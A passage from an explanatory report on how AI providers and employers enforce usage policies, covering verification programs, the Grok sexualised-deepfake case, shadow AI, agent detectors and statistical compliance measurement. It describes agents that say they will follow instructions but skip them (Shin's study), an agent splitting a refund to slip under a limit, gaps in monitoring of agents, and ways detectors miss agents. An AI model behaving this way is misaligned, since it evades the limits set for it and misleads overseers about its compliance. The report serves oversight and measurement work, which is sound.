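This is a reason to combine evidence over time, and it explains why a provider might reasonably answer the first question but investigate after the third. However, the follow-ups are not really independent. A novelist writing about a poisoning has reason to ask all of them, so three suspicious questions are much weaker evidence than the table suggests. The record makes it easier to tell the poisoner from the nurse than from the novelist. Three hundred pages of manuscript in the same account would be reassuring, though a determined poisoner could paste in someone else's writing.

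Combining evidence also fails if the user spreads the questions over several accounts or providers. Anthropic forbids customers from using multiple accounts to avoid detection or to return after a ban, but to enforce this it has to recognise when two accounts belong to the same person. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* reports that a privacy policy in force since 8 July 2026 introduced biometric identity verification for consumer accounts. This may make it harder for banned users to return, but honest users also lose some privacy.

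### Verified users and special contracts

Providers can also check the customer instead of the request. Customers can apply for adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. This is useful in computer security, where looking for a way into a server is ordinary work or a crime depending on whether the owner has authorised it, and the request to the model may be identical in both cases. Anthropic's policy permits such testing with the owner's authorisation, but its real-time safeguards may still block it unless the customer has adjusted safeguards.

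Verification suits people who have a licence or an employer who can vouch for them. A nurse, for example, can prove her profession, but a novelist has no licence to show. Providers still have to monitor verified accounts, because a few nurses have poisoned people. Verified accounts also attract more thieves because they give the user more access.

Some customers get different rules. OpenAI may grant a partner an exception for one approved use, after considering the partner, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. OpenAI must also approve any use in national security, intelligence or law enforcement. Anthropic may sign contracts with certain government customers that tailor its restrictions to their public mission and legal powers. This is arguably reasonable, since a public agency has legal duties and oversight that an anonymous user doesn't, but outsiders can't tell from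 the published policy which rules apply to which agency.

OpenAI used to review intended uses in advance much more widely than it does now. Until October 2022, developers had to wait for approval of their applications. OpenAI then dropped the wait, and two weeks later it dropped registration too, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring. Since 20 November 2026, it has again required prior approval for services that give other people direct access to its models. Otherwise, OpenAI might know only the service's account and nothing about the people using it.

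### How the policies differ

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) is the standard survey of these policies, though it is now somewhat old. Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct restrictions. Klyman warned that this variety could fragment the market, and that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their rules.

The policies of OpenAI and Anthropic still differ considerably:

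| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Erotic writing for adults | Forbidden | No general ban |
| Political campaigning | No general ban, but rules against deception | Forbidden |
| Real-money gambling | No specific rule | Forbidden |
| Police decisions about whom to investigate or arrest | Forbidden | Only with OpenAI's approval |
| Screening job applicants | A qualified person must review the AI's recommendation, and applicants must know AI was involved | No automated high-stakes decisions without human review |
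| Training another AI model on the outputs | Only with Anthropic's authorisation | Forbidden if the model is meant to replace OpenAI's, unless the customer's contract permits it |

A campaign consultant whom OpenAI turns away may therefore be able to do the same work with Claude. A business that uses both companies' models has to follow the stricter rule in each row, or keep track of which model it uses for each job.

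OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their rules since Klyman's survey. In October 2025, OpenAI adopted one set of policies for all its products. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) added rules on cyberattacks and agents, and limited the extra requirements for high-risk uses to consumer-facing products. The current version, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates to 12 November 2026, applies those requirements to anyone who uses Claude for high-risk advice or decisions, including an employer that ranks its own applicants. Where the law permits, it no longer requires human review of some decisions that are wholly favourable to the person, such as paying an insurance claim.

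Klyman's complaint about enforcement is still partly justified. Anthropic now publishes the total number of bans, but it doesn't break them down by rule, so nobody outside the company can tell how many were for fraud and how many were for living in an unsupported country.

### Downloaded models and deleted records

All of these controls depend on the provider receiving the customer's requests. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately. The developer then has no requests to check and no account to ban. It can still set licence terms, and the model may refuse some requests because of its training, but users can retrain it to remove the refusals. For example, OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, so if the retailer runs that model on its own servers, OpenAI has no record of what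 the retailer does with it.

Some business customers also arrange for a provider not to store their requests and responses. A classifier can still check each request as it passes through, but if a pattern of use looks suspicious a month later, the provider can't reread the conversations. Appeals are harder to judge for the same reason. The retailer might well want this arrangement because it would reduce the risk of leaking the unreleased results that rule 5 protects, but it would also appeal to customers who want to hide policy violations.

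### The Grok images

None of these difficulties explains what happened with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. Grok ran on xAI's own systems and posted many of its images in public. Users asked it to undress real people in photographs, so the purpose of a request was usually plain. An adult in a photograph might have consented, but a provider can refuse such requests by default, and a child's consent is irrelevant.

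xAI's acceptable use policy at the time prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users nevertheless got Grok to produce such images with a photo and a few words. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* gives an estimate by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Even if these estimates are too high by a large factor, there were far too many images for the cause to be a few users who had found an obscure trick.

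The company first blamed users. In early January, X said that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face consequences (quoted in Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). In July, xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, 2026). Such users broke xAI's rules, but xAI's own system produced the images and could have refused the requests.

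By 15 January, X had told Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, that it had put preventive measures in place. The limits varied by jurisdiction, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform. This alone doesn't prove that Grok could still make new ones, because the images may predate the measures.

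Regulators have moved more slowly. Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January, but in February it explained that UK law covers only some AI chatbots, and it left xAI outside the case, though it could still investigate X. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such cases, records that Ofcom's researchers planned to test X and Grok in February and March with their own accounts and devices. Such tests are valuable because they examine what the system does, whatever the company's policy says. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, and had reached no finding by then (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom had also found that some accounts without age verification could open pornography on X, and X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it.

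The European Union's case began on 26 January, when the European Commission announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok. The case was still unresolved in early December. EU law requires X to report on such risks every year, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". A new EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the week Vergnolle's article was published. Vergnolle questions whether more rules will help if regulators don't enforce the existing ones.

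Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that the Grok deepfakes had broken Canadian privacy law (The Canadian Press, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, 2026).

In the United States, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Elon Musk's companies in November. They allege that Grok's "spicy mode" was designed to produce nudity (AP, *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026) and that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards (Popular AI, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, 2026). Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. No court has ruled on these claims. If Oregon wins, a provider could be liable for a missing control even when its written policy clearly forbade what its customers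 did.

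## AI use that never passes through the controls

xAI could have checked every request to Grok, but an employer is rarely so well placed. Suppose a clerk at the retailer has forty complaints to summarise before a meeting. She opens her work email on her own phone, copies the complaints with the customers' names and addresses, and pastes them into her personal chatbot account. This breaks rule 6, which allows customer data only in approved AI tools. The retailer may have a filter on its office network that recognises customer data perfectly, but the clerk's message goes over a mobile network and never reaches it.

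Coverage is the share of relevant activity that reaches an enforcement point:

coverage = relevant actions that reach an enforcement point / all relevant actions

If staff put customer data into AI tools 1,000 times a month and 700 of those messages pass through the filter, coverage is 70%. A reference monitor's check must always run, so the filter doesn't meet that requirement. The filter probably covers a smaller share of the violations, because people who know about it have a reason to use their phones for whatever it would block. If 100 of the 1,000 messages break rule 6 and staff send 90 of those from phones, even a perfect filter stops only 10% of the violations.

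Coverage also depends on whether one counts tools or use. WalkMe's *The State of Digital Adoption 2026* (2026) reports that executives estimated their organisations had 21 AI tools on average, while WalkMe's software recorded an average of 80. The two averages may come from different companies. But even an employer that knows about only 21 of its 80 tools probably knows about most of the use. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) analyses browser data from the security company LayerX, in which more than 20% of staff use the top four AI applications, but fewer than 5% use any application outside the top ten.

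Since a control's log leaves out whatever bypassed the control, employers have to estimate the total from surveys or other records.

### What the surveys measured

Most available figures come from companies that sell something related to the problem. The most quoted recent ones are from Gartner (2026), IBM (2026), WalkMe, and UpGuard's *The State of Shadow AI*.

| Survey | Sample | Finding | What the sponsor sells |
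|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries, early 2026 | 88% of employees with company AI tools also use personal ones for business tasks | Research and advice |
| IBM | 602 organisations that had a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026 | 32% had an AI governance policy in place | Security software |
| WalkMe | 2,050 office workers in 14 countries, at organisations with at least 1,000 employees | 34% don't know which AI tools their employer approves | Software that guides staff through other software |
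| UpGuard | 1,000 employees and 500 security leaders | 81% of employees use unapproved AI tools | Security software |

Some employers allow personal tools, so Gartner's 88% doesn't measure rule-breaking. The figure also covers only people who have a company tool. Gartner's announcement doesn't include the exact question, so someone who tried a personal chatbot once may count the same as someone who uses one every day.

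The IBM figure comes from the full report behind the company's press release. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) adds that 33% of the organisations were still developing a policy and 35% had none. The share with a finished policy was 37% a year earlier, but each year's study covers different organisations. All the organisations studied had suffered a breach, so the study can't show whether a policy makes one less likely. The sample also isn't random, and the researchers believe it favours organisations with mature security programmes. If so, finished policies may be even rarer elsewhere. Only 29% regularly audited for unapproved AI, so some of the organisations with a policy may know little about whether staff follow it.

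WalkMe's 34% appears in its press release, *Enterprises Lose 51 Workdays Per Employee to Technology Friction Annually* (2026). The same survey found that 45% of workers had used unapproved AI in the past 30 days. About eight months earlier, SAP (2025), WalkMe's parent company, had reported nearly 80%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier survey polled only Americans who already used AI at work, whereas 33% of the workers in the later one hadn't used AI at all. Among those who had, the 45% becomes about 67%.

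A survey sponsor that sells a remedy benefits from a high figure and can choose a broad definition. WalkMe, for example, counts the use of approved tools with unauthorised data as shadow AI. Self-reporting, however, may make the figures too low. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 study of 48,000 people in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. People who hide their AI use from an employer may also hide it from a survey. Workers who don't know which tools are approved also can't accurately report whether they have used an unapproved one.

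### What traffic records add

Network traffic records can measure AI use without relying on people to report it honestly. Netskope, which sells network security, found that the share of AI users at its customers who used personal AI applications fell from 78% to 47% in a year. The share with company-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%, and 9% switched between the two.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Gartner's. If 62% of users have a managed account and 9% use both kinds, only about 15% of those with a managed account also use a personal one, compared with Gartner's 88%. The samples may explain part of the difference, since Netskope's customers have bought tools to control this behaviour. Gartner's respondents could also report what they did on their phones, which would mostly be absent from Netskope's records. The true figure for a typical company is probably between the two.

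LayerX counted conversations instead of people. Employees held 47% of their workplace AI conversations through personal accounts. Of the conversations under a company email address, 14.4% ran on a personal subscription, so the company's contract with the AI provider didn't protect the data. Together, these figures mean that about 55% of conversations took place outside a company subscription.

### Five ways to find unapproved tools

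A network proxy is a server that company traffic passes through on its way to the internet. It can record that a laptop connected to a chatbot, usually by comparing the address with a catalogue of known services. Microsoft's catalogue has more than 31,000 applications, but as Canale and Soulis point out, its product can't discover an application that isn't in the catalogue. A proxy also can't identify which program on the laptop made the connection, so an approved application and an employee's own script look the same if both use the same AI provider. The proxy misses laptops outside the office unless they have software that routes their traffic through it.

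A browser extension runs before traffic is encrypted, so it can record which account an employee is using and what she pastes. It misses desktop applications, agents that run from a command line, and any browser without the extension. Employees also install their own AI extensions, which the company needs to list. *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks* (Gomez, 2026) reports that nearly 75% of these extensions request high or critical permissions.

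Data-loss prevention software searches outgoing text and files for confidential material, typically by looking for copies of known documents or patterns such as card numbers. It would probably recognise an exported customer list, but Akamai argues that it often misses screenshots and fragments spread over a long conversation. A description such as "the woman in Leeds whose three kettles all leaked" may identify a customer without matching any pattern. The software also finds only what a company has set it to look for. Netskope's average customer detected 223 violations a month involving AI applications, but half of its customers had no enforceable data rules for them, so the real number is probably higher.

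Device management software lists the programs installed on company laptops and can remove forbidden ones. The list includes installed chatbots but doesn't show whether anyone uses them. A script of a few dozen lines won't be on the list because it has no installer. The software doesn't cover personal devices unless their owners have enrolled them.

Sign-in records show which outside services employees use with their company login, and expense claims show which subscriptions they ask the company to pay for. ComplexDiscovery recommends checking both. They are easy to check because the company already has them, but they miss a free account that someone opened with a private email address.

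All five would miss the clerk's message from her phone. The retailer could instead stop unmanaged phones from opening work email, or block copying from it. Both measures apply to the customer data, so they work whichever chatbot the clerk uses. She could still photograph her laptop screen, but that takes more effort, and she would be more likely to realise she was breaking a rule.

### Agents outside the gateway

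An agent that has the payment system's password can bypass the gateway and call the payment system directly. The retailer can prevent this by having the payment system accept the agent's refunds only from the gateway. A direct call then fails, even if nobody knew the agent had the password.

Employees can also connect agents to tools that no gateway covers. Many agents connect through small programs called MCP servers, which use a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's data on nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had installed at least one MCP server. Some of these servers were missing from their companies' central inventories.

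Coding agents such as Claude Code often run on an employee's laptop with all of that employee's access rights. If the model runs on the laptop too, a proxy has no outside traffic to record. Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows laptops that looks mainly for programs that connect to a known AI service and also run commands. They tested it on 12 imitation agents and nine harmless programs, three of which were "behavioural twins" that did exactly what an agent did but connected to an ordinary service.

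Two simpler rules, which ignored the service's identity, each flagged all three twins and an ordinary software installation. The detector flagged none of the harmless programs and found each of the 12 agents in at least three of five runs.

The tests made detection easier than it would be in normal use, because scans ran within seconds of each agent's start, whereas the detector normally scans once an hour. A later scan can miss AI providers that share internet addresses with unrelated services. The detector recognises these providers from Windows' temporary record of recently visited names, and in the tests these entries expired within five minutes. Scans at random moments found an intermittent agent 15 times out of 40. The detector also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a virtual Linux system on the same laptop, and one that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary.

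Software the company has already approved can also gain AI features. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) lists these embedded features among the sources of shadow AI. About 95% of users in Netskope's European data use applications with AI features, according to Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations*. Suppose the retailer's helpdesk software adds a button that summarises complaints using another company's model. Customer data then goes to an AI service that nobody at the retailer has assessed, while the proxy records only a connection to the approved helpdesk. Staff could reasonably think rule 6 allows the button. The retailer should ask its suppliers to announce such features in advance and leave them off until someone has reviewed them.

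AI companies have such gaps too. In 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI was not monitoring parts of its internal agent activity. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

### Which responses reduce unapproved use

An employer can block unapproved tools, provide a better approved one, train its staff, or punish employees who break the rules. No controlled trial seems to have compared these options, so the evidence consists of surveys and before-and-after figures.

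The evidence is best for supplying an approved tool. In Netskope's figures, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% in a year, which is consistent with many employees switching when they get a company account. But the number of AI users at its average customer tripled over the same year. If those shares apply to the average customer, the number of people with personal accounts rose by about 80%, though company accounts may still have prevented a much larger rise.

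The quality of approved AI tools probably has a large effect on whether employees use personal ones. Gartner found that people who use both company and personal tools are 1.7 times as likely to report significant time savings as those who use only company tools. In a survey reported by the Journal of Accountancy, 52% of employees said their employer provides approved AI tools, but only 33% said those tools fully meet their needs. Gartner recommends that companies improve their own tools, which seems sensible, but it doesn't report whether personal use fell at companies that did.

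The evidence for blocking is mixed. Netskope reports that 90% of organisations block at least some AI applications. The number of AI applications it tracks rose from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, but the number in the average organisation rose only from six to eight. Netskope credits blocking for this, although most of the new applications may have had few users. UpGuard found that 45% of workers find ways around blocks. Both findings can be true, because Netskope's records would not include an employee who gets around a block by using her phone. Blocking probably works best for tools that few employees need. Blocking a popular chatbot without offering an alternative may mainly reduce how much AI use the employer's controls cover.

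UpGuard concludes from a correlation that training increases unapproved AI use. According to SC Media, employees who said they understood the security requirements for AI were also more likely to use unapproved tools regularly. UpGuard thinks that knowledge makes people more confident in their own judgement of the risks. But the correlation could also arise without any effect from training, if people who use AI a lot learn more about the requirements. Basic information is still worth giving, because the 34% of workers who don't know which tools are approved can't deliberately follow a rule like the retailer's.

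In WalkMe's survey, 78% of executives said they need to discipline employees for using shadow AI, but none of these surveys shows that discipline works. It also seems unfair as a first step when only 21% of workers say anyone has ever warned them about AI policies. Senior staff would often be among those punished, since 88% of the security leaders in UpGuard's survey use unapproved tools themselves. Punishment may also make people hide their use more carefully. The law firm CMS warns in *Shadow AI* (2026) that even a ban can have this effect if the employer doesn't explain it.

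The retailer could produce better evidence itself by giving an improved tool to half of its teams three months before the others and comparing how often each half connects to personal accounts. An anonymous survey of both halves would help show whether use had merely moved to phones.

### Unclear rules and workplace privacy

Many employees who use unapproved tools have reason to think they are doing nothing wrong. In the survey reported in the Journal of Accountancy, 57% of those who had shared possibly sensitive information with such tools said their direct managers knew about it and supported it. Of all employees surveyed, 23% said their company had no official policy on such tools. If the clerk's manager told her to "just use ChatGPT", the retailer has a problem with its managers as well as a breach of rule 6. A short list of approved tools, with examples of what counts as customer data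 and a quick way to request a new tool, would give employees less excuse for breaking the rule.

The employer still has a legitimate interest in what staff paste. CMS explains that under UK and EU data protection law, an organisation remains responsible for personal data even if an employee put it into an unauthorised tool. The customers whose complaints the clerk copied also have an interest in their privacy.

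Monitoring employees also intrudes on their privacy. An extension that records every prompt may record an employee's question about an illness or a dispute with her manager. Canale and Soulis designed their detector to collect only tool names and a few technical details, never prompts or files. They acknowledge that even so, hourly records of an active tool show when someone works with it.

European law limits such monitoring. Canale and Soulis explain that an employer normally can't rely on consent, because employees are rarely free to refuse. The employer needs another legal basis, usually its legitimate interest in security. It must also tell employees about the monitoring and collect no more data than necessary. In France, an employer with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council before introducing monitoring technology, and the data protection authority generally considers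 permanent surveillance excessive.

Canale and Soulis argue that an employer should inform employees before blocking anything. Their detector shows the employee a notice about the company's policy and approved tools, and records that she has acknowledged it. Microsoft's comparable scans run silently. The notice is fairer to employees and might persuade some of them to switch to approved tools, but nobody has tested whether it does.

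A detector that never reads content also can't show whether someone broke rule 6. It can show that the clerk used a personal chatbot, but not whether she pasted in forty complaints or asked for a synonym. To find out, the retailer would have to read her prompts or ask her. Asking seems the better first step, provided that employees can admit a mistake without being punished. The retailer can also limit who may export or copy the most sensitive records, which protects customers without monitoring every conversation staff have with an AI.

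## Measuring whether behaviour matches the policy

A log of blocked actions can't measure compliance, because it omits the violations that the control didn't stop and may include actions that the policy permits. Suppose the retailer's gateway blocked 300 refunds in May and 100 in June. The customer-service agent may have requested fewer forbidden refunds, but a developer may instead have switched a rule to trial mode, or another team may have connected its agent directly to the payment system.

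To find out whether the policy works, the retailer has to answer three questions separately.

| Question | Method | Likely causes of a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code match the document? | The policy's owner writes test cases, and a developer runs them | A misread rule, or one that nobody encoded |
| Does the control follow the code? | A developer replays past traffic in trial mode | A missing field or a wrong setting |
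| Does behaviour follow the document? | People review samples of flagged and unflagged activity | Either of the above, a bypass, or a judge model's mistake |

A good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to another. With the split $140 refund, for example, the control followed the code but the agent still broke rule 1. Behaviour can also match the document only because no customer has asked for a large refund yet.

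### Test cases and replay

In the earlier example, the managers wrote seven test cases for rule 1, and the code gave the right answer in four. The managers chose difficult cases on purpose, so this result doesn't mean the code is 57% accurate. The failures show what to fix, but the retailer needs real traffic to measure how often such cases come up. The retailer should keep the cases, add one whenever a refund causes an argument, and run them all again after every change to the rules or tools.

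In a replay, a developer runs last month's recorded tool calls through the rules without sending anything to the payment system. Trial mode does the same with live traffic. Either way, the managers get a list of actions the control would have blocked and can look for false blocks before one affects a customer. To check that the control follows the code, the developer also works out the correct verdicts independently, for example by listing every refund above $100 that has no approval in the retailer's own records. If the control allowed one of these, there is a fault somewhere between the rule and the verdict.

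The results of a trial are easy to misread. Kanno (2025), in *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, set a $1,000 refund limit in AWS's service, switched it to log-only mode and requested refunds of $500 and $2,000. Both went through. Apart from the amounts, their entries in the application log looked the same, and the denial of the $2,000 refund appeared only in a separate trace. Someone who read only the log would have thought that the limit allowed the $2,000 refund, and someone who counted denials in the traces might have thought that the limit had blocked it.

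Trial mode also gives wrong results for rules about totals. Suppose a customer has received $270 in refunds this month and asks for another $90. If the control enforces rule 3, it blocks the $90, so the total stays at $270 and a later refund of $20 is allowed. In trial mode the $90 goes out, the total rises to $360, and the control records a denial for the $20 too. The trial overstates how many refunds the rule would block.

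A replay can't show that the control still works today, so the retailer could send one forbidden request a day from a test account and check that no money moves. This would quickly reveal a refund limit left in trial mode.

### What a decision record needs

All of these checks depend on records that let somebody reconstruct a decision months later. For the $140 blender refund, a usable record would contain at least this:

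| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time and identity | 3 June, 14:02; customer-service agent, acting for customer 5512 |
| Rule version | Rule 1, version 7 |
| Inputs | Refund of 14,000 cents on order 8841; no approval found |
| Verdict and mode | Deny; enforcing |
| Reason | Above 10,000 cents without a manager's approval |
| Final effect | No payment; case sent to a manager |

A reviewer needs the recorded rule version to tell whether a $120 refund broke the limit in force that day, and the recorded inputs to run the decision again. Koch proposes a good test for these records: whether a third party could later determine which rule applied, whether the control ran, and which person or service was responsible for the decision.

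The trace in Kanno's test would only partly pass. It had the verdict, the reason, the mode and a list of the rules that decided the case, but no version number for the rules. The amount was in the application log, so the retailer would have to join the two records and then add the final effect from the payment system.

The agent's own account is poor evidence of whether it followed the policy. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) describes an assistant that agrees to open fifty files one at a time, then summarises them all with a single call. In Shin's tests, models followed instructions to keep an audit trail 97% of the time, but followed instructions to read files individually or mask private data at most 4% of the time. When Shin removed the tools that let the model delegate the work, compliance rose from 0% to 75%. Shin argues that nobody can reliably detect such gaps from the model's words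 alone. A reviewer at the retailer therefore needs the tool calls and payment records as well as the chat.

### Estimating violations from two samples

Suppose the retailer has records of 1,000,000 interactions, and its controls flagged 10,000 of them without blocking any. Reviewers read a random sample of 500 flagged interactions and find 100 violations. They also read a random sample of 2,000 unflagged interactions and find four violations.

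Flagged: 10,000 × 100/500 = 2,000 violations

Unflagged: 990,000 × 4/2,000 = 1,980 violations

Share that the controls noticed: 2,000 / (2,000 + 1,980) = about 50%

A team that reviewed only flagged interactions would have found about half of the violations and could not have known about the rest. If the controls had blocked everything they flagged, the 2,000 flagged violations would have been failed attempts, and only the 1,980 unflagged ones would have happened.

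The estimate for unflagged interactions is very uncertain because it rests on four cases. Each represents 495 violations, so finding one more or one fewer by chance would change the estimate by a quarter.

| Group | Estimated violations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | About 1,660 to 2,380 |
| Unflagged | 1,980 | About 540 to 5,070 |

Even if the 2,000 were exactly right, the controls could have detected anywhere from 28% to 79% of the violations. The best single estimate is about half, but the retailer should report the range with it.

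Even if the reviewers had found no violations, there could still have been some. If a share *p* of interactions are violations, the chance of finding none in *n* random samples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a clean sample shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below roughly 3/*n*. With 2,000 clean reviews, that limit is 0.15%, or almost 1,500 violations among the unflagged interactions. To be as confident that there were fewer than 100, the reviewers would need about 29,700 clean reviews.

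### Getting more from each review

Four times as many reviews would roughly halve the width of the interval, but at three minutes per review, they would take 400 hours instead of 100. It is usually better to sample only the interactions that could break the rules being checked. An interaction without a refund or voucher can't break the rules about paying them. Suppose only 40,000 of the unflagged interactions include a refund or voucher, and all 1,980 violations are among them. A random sample of 2,000 from this group would contain about 99 violations, which gives an interval of roughly 1,600 to 2,400 violations for the same amount of work. The retailer would still need a separate sample for rules that an agent can break through text alone, such as a rule against offering compensation that nobody asked for.

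Pinterest uses a more general version of this idea to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily sample in which a risk score makes suspicious or widely viewed items more likely to be selected. The calculation then corrects for this, so an item with ten times the usual chance of selection counts a tenth as much. Every item has some chance of selection, because otherwise the estimate would leave out violations the risk score missed.

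Pinterest has run this system daily for more than a year. Its estimates correlate only weakly with the number of confirmed user reports, which suggests that complaints are a poor measure of violations. Complaints would probably be an even worse measure at the retailer, where a customer who gets an undeserved voucher has no reason to complain.

### The chain of losses

The samples cover only interactions that the retailer has on record. To estimate what share of all violations the controls prevent, the retailer also has to count activity that bypasses them:

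share of violations prevented = coverage × share with an encoded rule × detection rate

Each factor applies only to the violations that remain after the previous step. With values of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.9, out of 1,000 violations that would happen without any controls:

| Step | Rate | Violations remaining in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Reach an enforcement point | 0.8 | 800 |
| Fall under an encoded rule | 0.75 | 600 |
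| Control detects and blocks them | 0.9 | 540 |

The controls prevent 54% of violations, although a vendor could truthfully advertise a 90% detection rate. Of the 460 violations that still happen, 200 bypass the controls, 200 break a requirement that nobody has written as a rule, and the detector misses only 60. A perfect detector would raise the share prevented to 60%. Closing the bypasses instead would raise it to 67.5%, and writing a rule for every requirement would raise it to 72%, so the retailer should probably work on those two gaps first.

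The formula is easy to misuse because its rates must describe violations, not activity in general. In the example of staff sending customer data from their phones, the office filter covered 70% of messages but only 10% of violations, so using 0.7 for coverage would overstate its effect sevenfold. Similarly, encoding three-quarters of a policy's requirements may not address three-quarters of violations, since people and agents may mostly break the remaining quarter.

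Coverage for refunds is fairly easy to measure by comparing the gateway's log with the payment system's records. Reviewers can estimate the other two rates by marking, for each violation they find, whether a rule existed for it and whether the control flagged it. For staff who use private phones, the retailer has only surveys and rough guesses. The result also assumes that a blocked action stays blocked. If the agent responds to a denial by splitting the refund, the control has only delayed the violation.

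### Calibrating a judge model as reviewer

A judge model can review far more interactions than people can. Dobi and colleagues estimate that their language model labels a sample about 15 times as fast as people do, for less than a tenth of the cost. But the judge makes its own mistakes, so the retailer first has to compare it with human reviewers on the same cases. This comparison gives the share of violations that the judge catches, *r*, and the share of permitted interactions that it wrongly flags, *f*. If the true violation rate is *θ*, the judge will flag

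measured rate = *rθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*)

and rearranging this gives a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

*θ* = (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Suppose the judge reviews 20,000 unflagged interactions and flags 236, or 1.18%. If *r* is 90% and *f* is 1%, the corrected rate is about 0.2%. The corrected rate rises to 0.31% if *f* is 0.9% and falls to 0.09% if *f* is 1.1%. To know *f* to within a tenth of a percentage point, the retailer would need people to label about 38,000 permitted interactions, and the judge was meant to avoid that kind of manual work. The correction works much better when violations are common.

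For rare violations, it takes less work to have people check only what the judge flags. If they find that 36 of the 236 are real, and the judge catches 90% of violations, the sample contained about 40, or 0.2%. That suggests about 2,000 violations among all the unflagged interactions, with an interval of roughly 1,400 to 2,700, much narrower than the one from 2,000 human reviews. The weakest part of this estimate is the 90%, which may be too high if the retailer measured it on violations that the original controls had caught, since those may have been easier to detect. If the judge catches only 60%, there are about 3,000 violations instead of 2,000.

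Calibration cases should therefore come from the same population the judge will review. For this reason, Pinterest has people label a random subset of its regular sample. It normally reports the uncorrected rate internally, but applies the correction when *f* exceeds about a tenth of that rate, or when the judge's bias is nearly as large as the changes the company wants to detect.

The correction can make a large difference. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a language model to look for signs of vulnerable people in 2,977 UK police incident logs. Correcting for the model's errors lowered the estimate for every type of vulnerability, and the intervals remained wide, especially for the rarer types. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) reports that people who use judge models typically give a single figure with no interval. An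 interval has to include the uncertainty from both the calibration sample and the main sample.

The judge also doesn't need to review what a program can check. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, first counts violations that a program can verify, and uses a judge only for the remaining runs. If a program finds violations in 10% of runs and the judge flags 20% of the rest, the combined estimate is 10% + 90% × 20% = 28%. If the judge correctly classifies 90% of violations and 90% of permitted runs, correcting for its errors reduces this to about 21%. The 10% is a lower bound that doesn't depend on the judge. The retailer could divide its review in the same way.

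### When reviewers disagree

Calibration treats the human answer as correct, but people disagree too. Suppose two managers each read the same 200 conversations and decide whether the agent broke rule 4. They both find a violation in 20, both find none in 150, and disagree about 30. They agree 85% of the time, which seems good. But each found violations in 35 conversations, and two people who picked 35 at random would agree 71% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

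(0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = about 0.48

The managers' agreement is therefore only about halfway between chance and perfect. A judge model can't be more accurate than the labels it is compared with, and here those labels depend a good deal on which manager wrote them.

The managers should decide without knowing the control's verdict or each other's. They should then sort the disagreements by cause. If one of them overlooked a message, they can correct the label. If they read the rule differently, as they might with "what are you going to do about this?", the policy's owner has to decide and add the answer to the policy. Pinterest validates its labels by a majority vote of three people. This settles each case, but repeated two-to-one votes on similar cases probably mean the rule needs rewriting.

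Until the owner decides, the retailer can report both results. If two of the four violations in the unflagged sample depend on a disputed reading, the estimate is 990 under one reading and 1,980 under the other.

### Drift

A control that works well this month can fail later without anyone touching its code, because something around it has changed. This is called drift, and it can start in several places:

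- **The model.** An updated model may respond to a denied refund by trying two smaller ones, which the old model never did.
- **The tools.** If a new version of the payment system uses dollars instead of cents, a limit of 10,000 now allows refunds of up to $10,000.
- **The staff.** A manager who moves to another department may stay on the list of people who can approve refunds.
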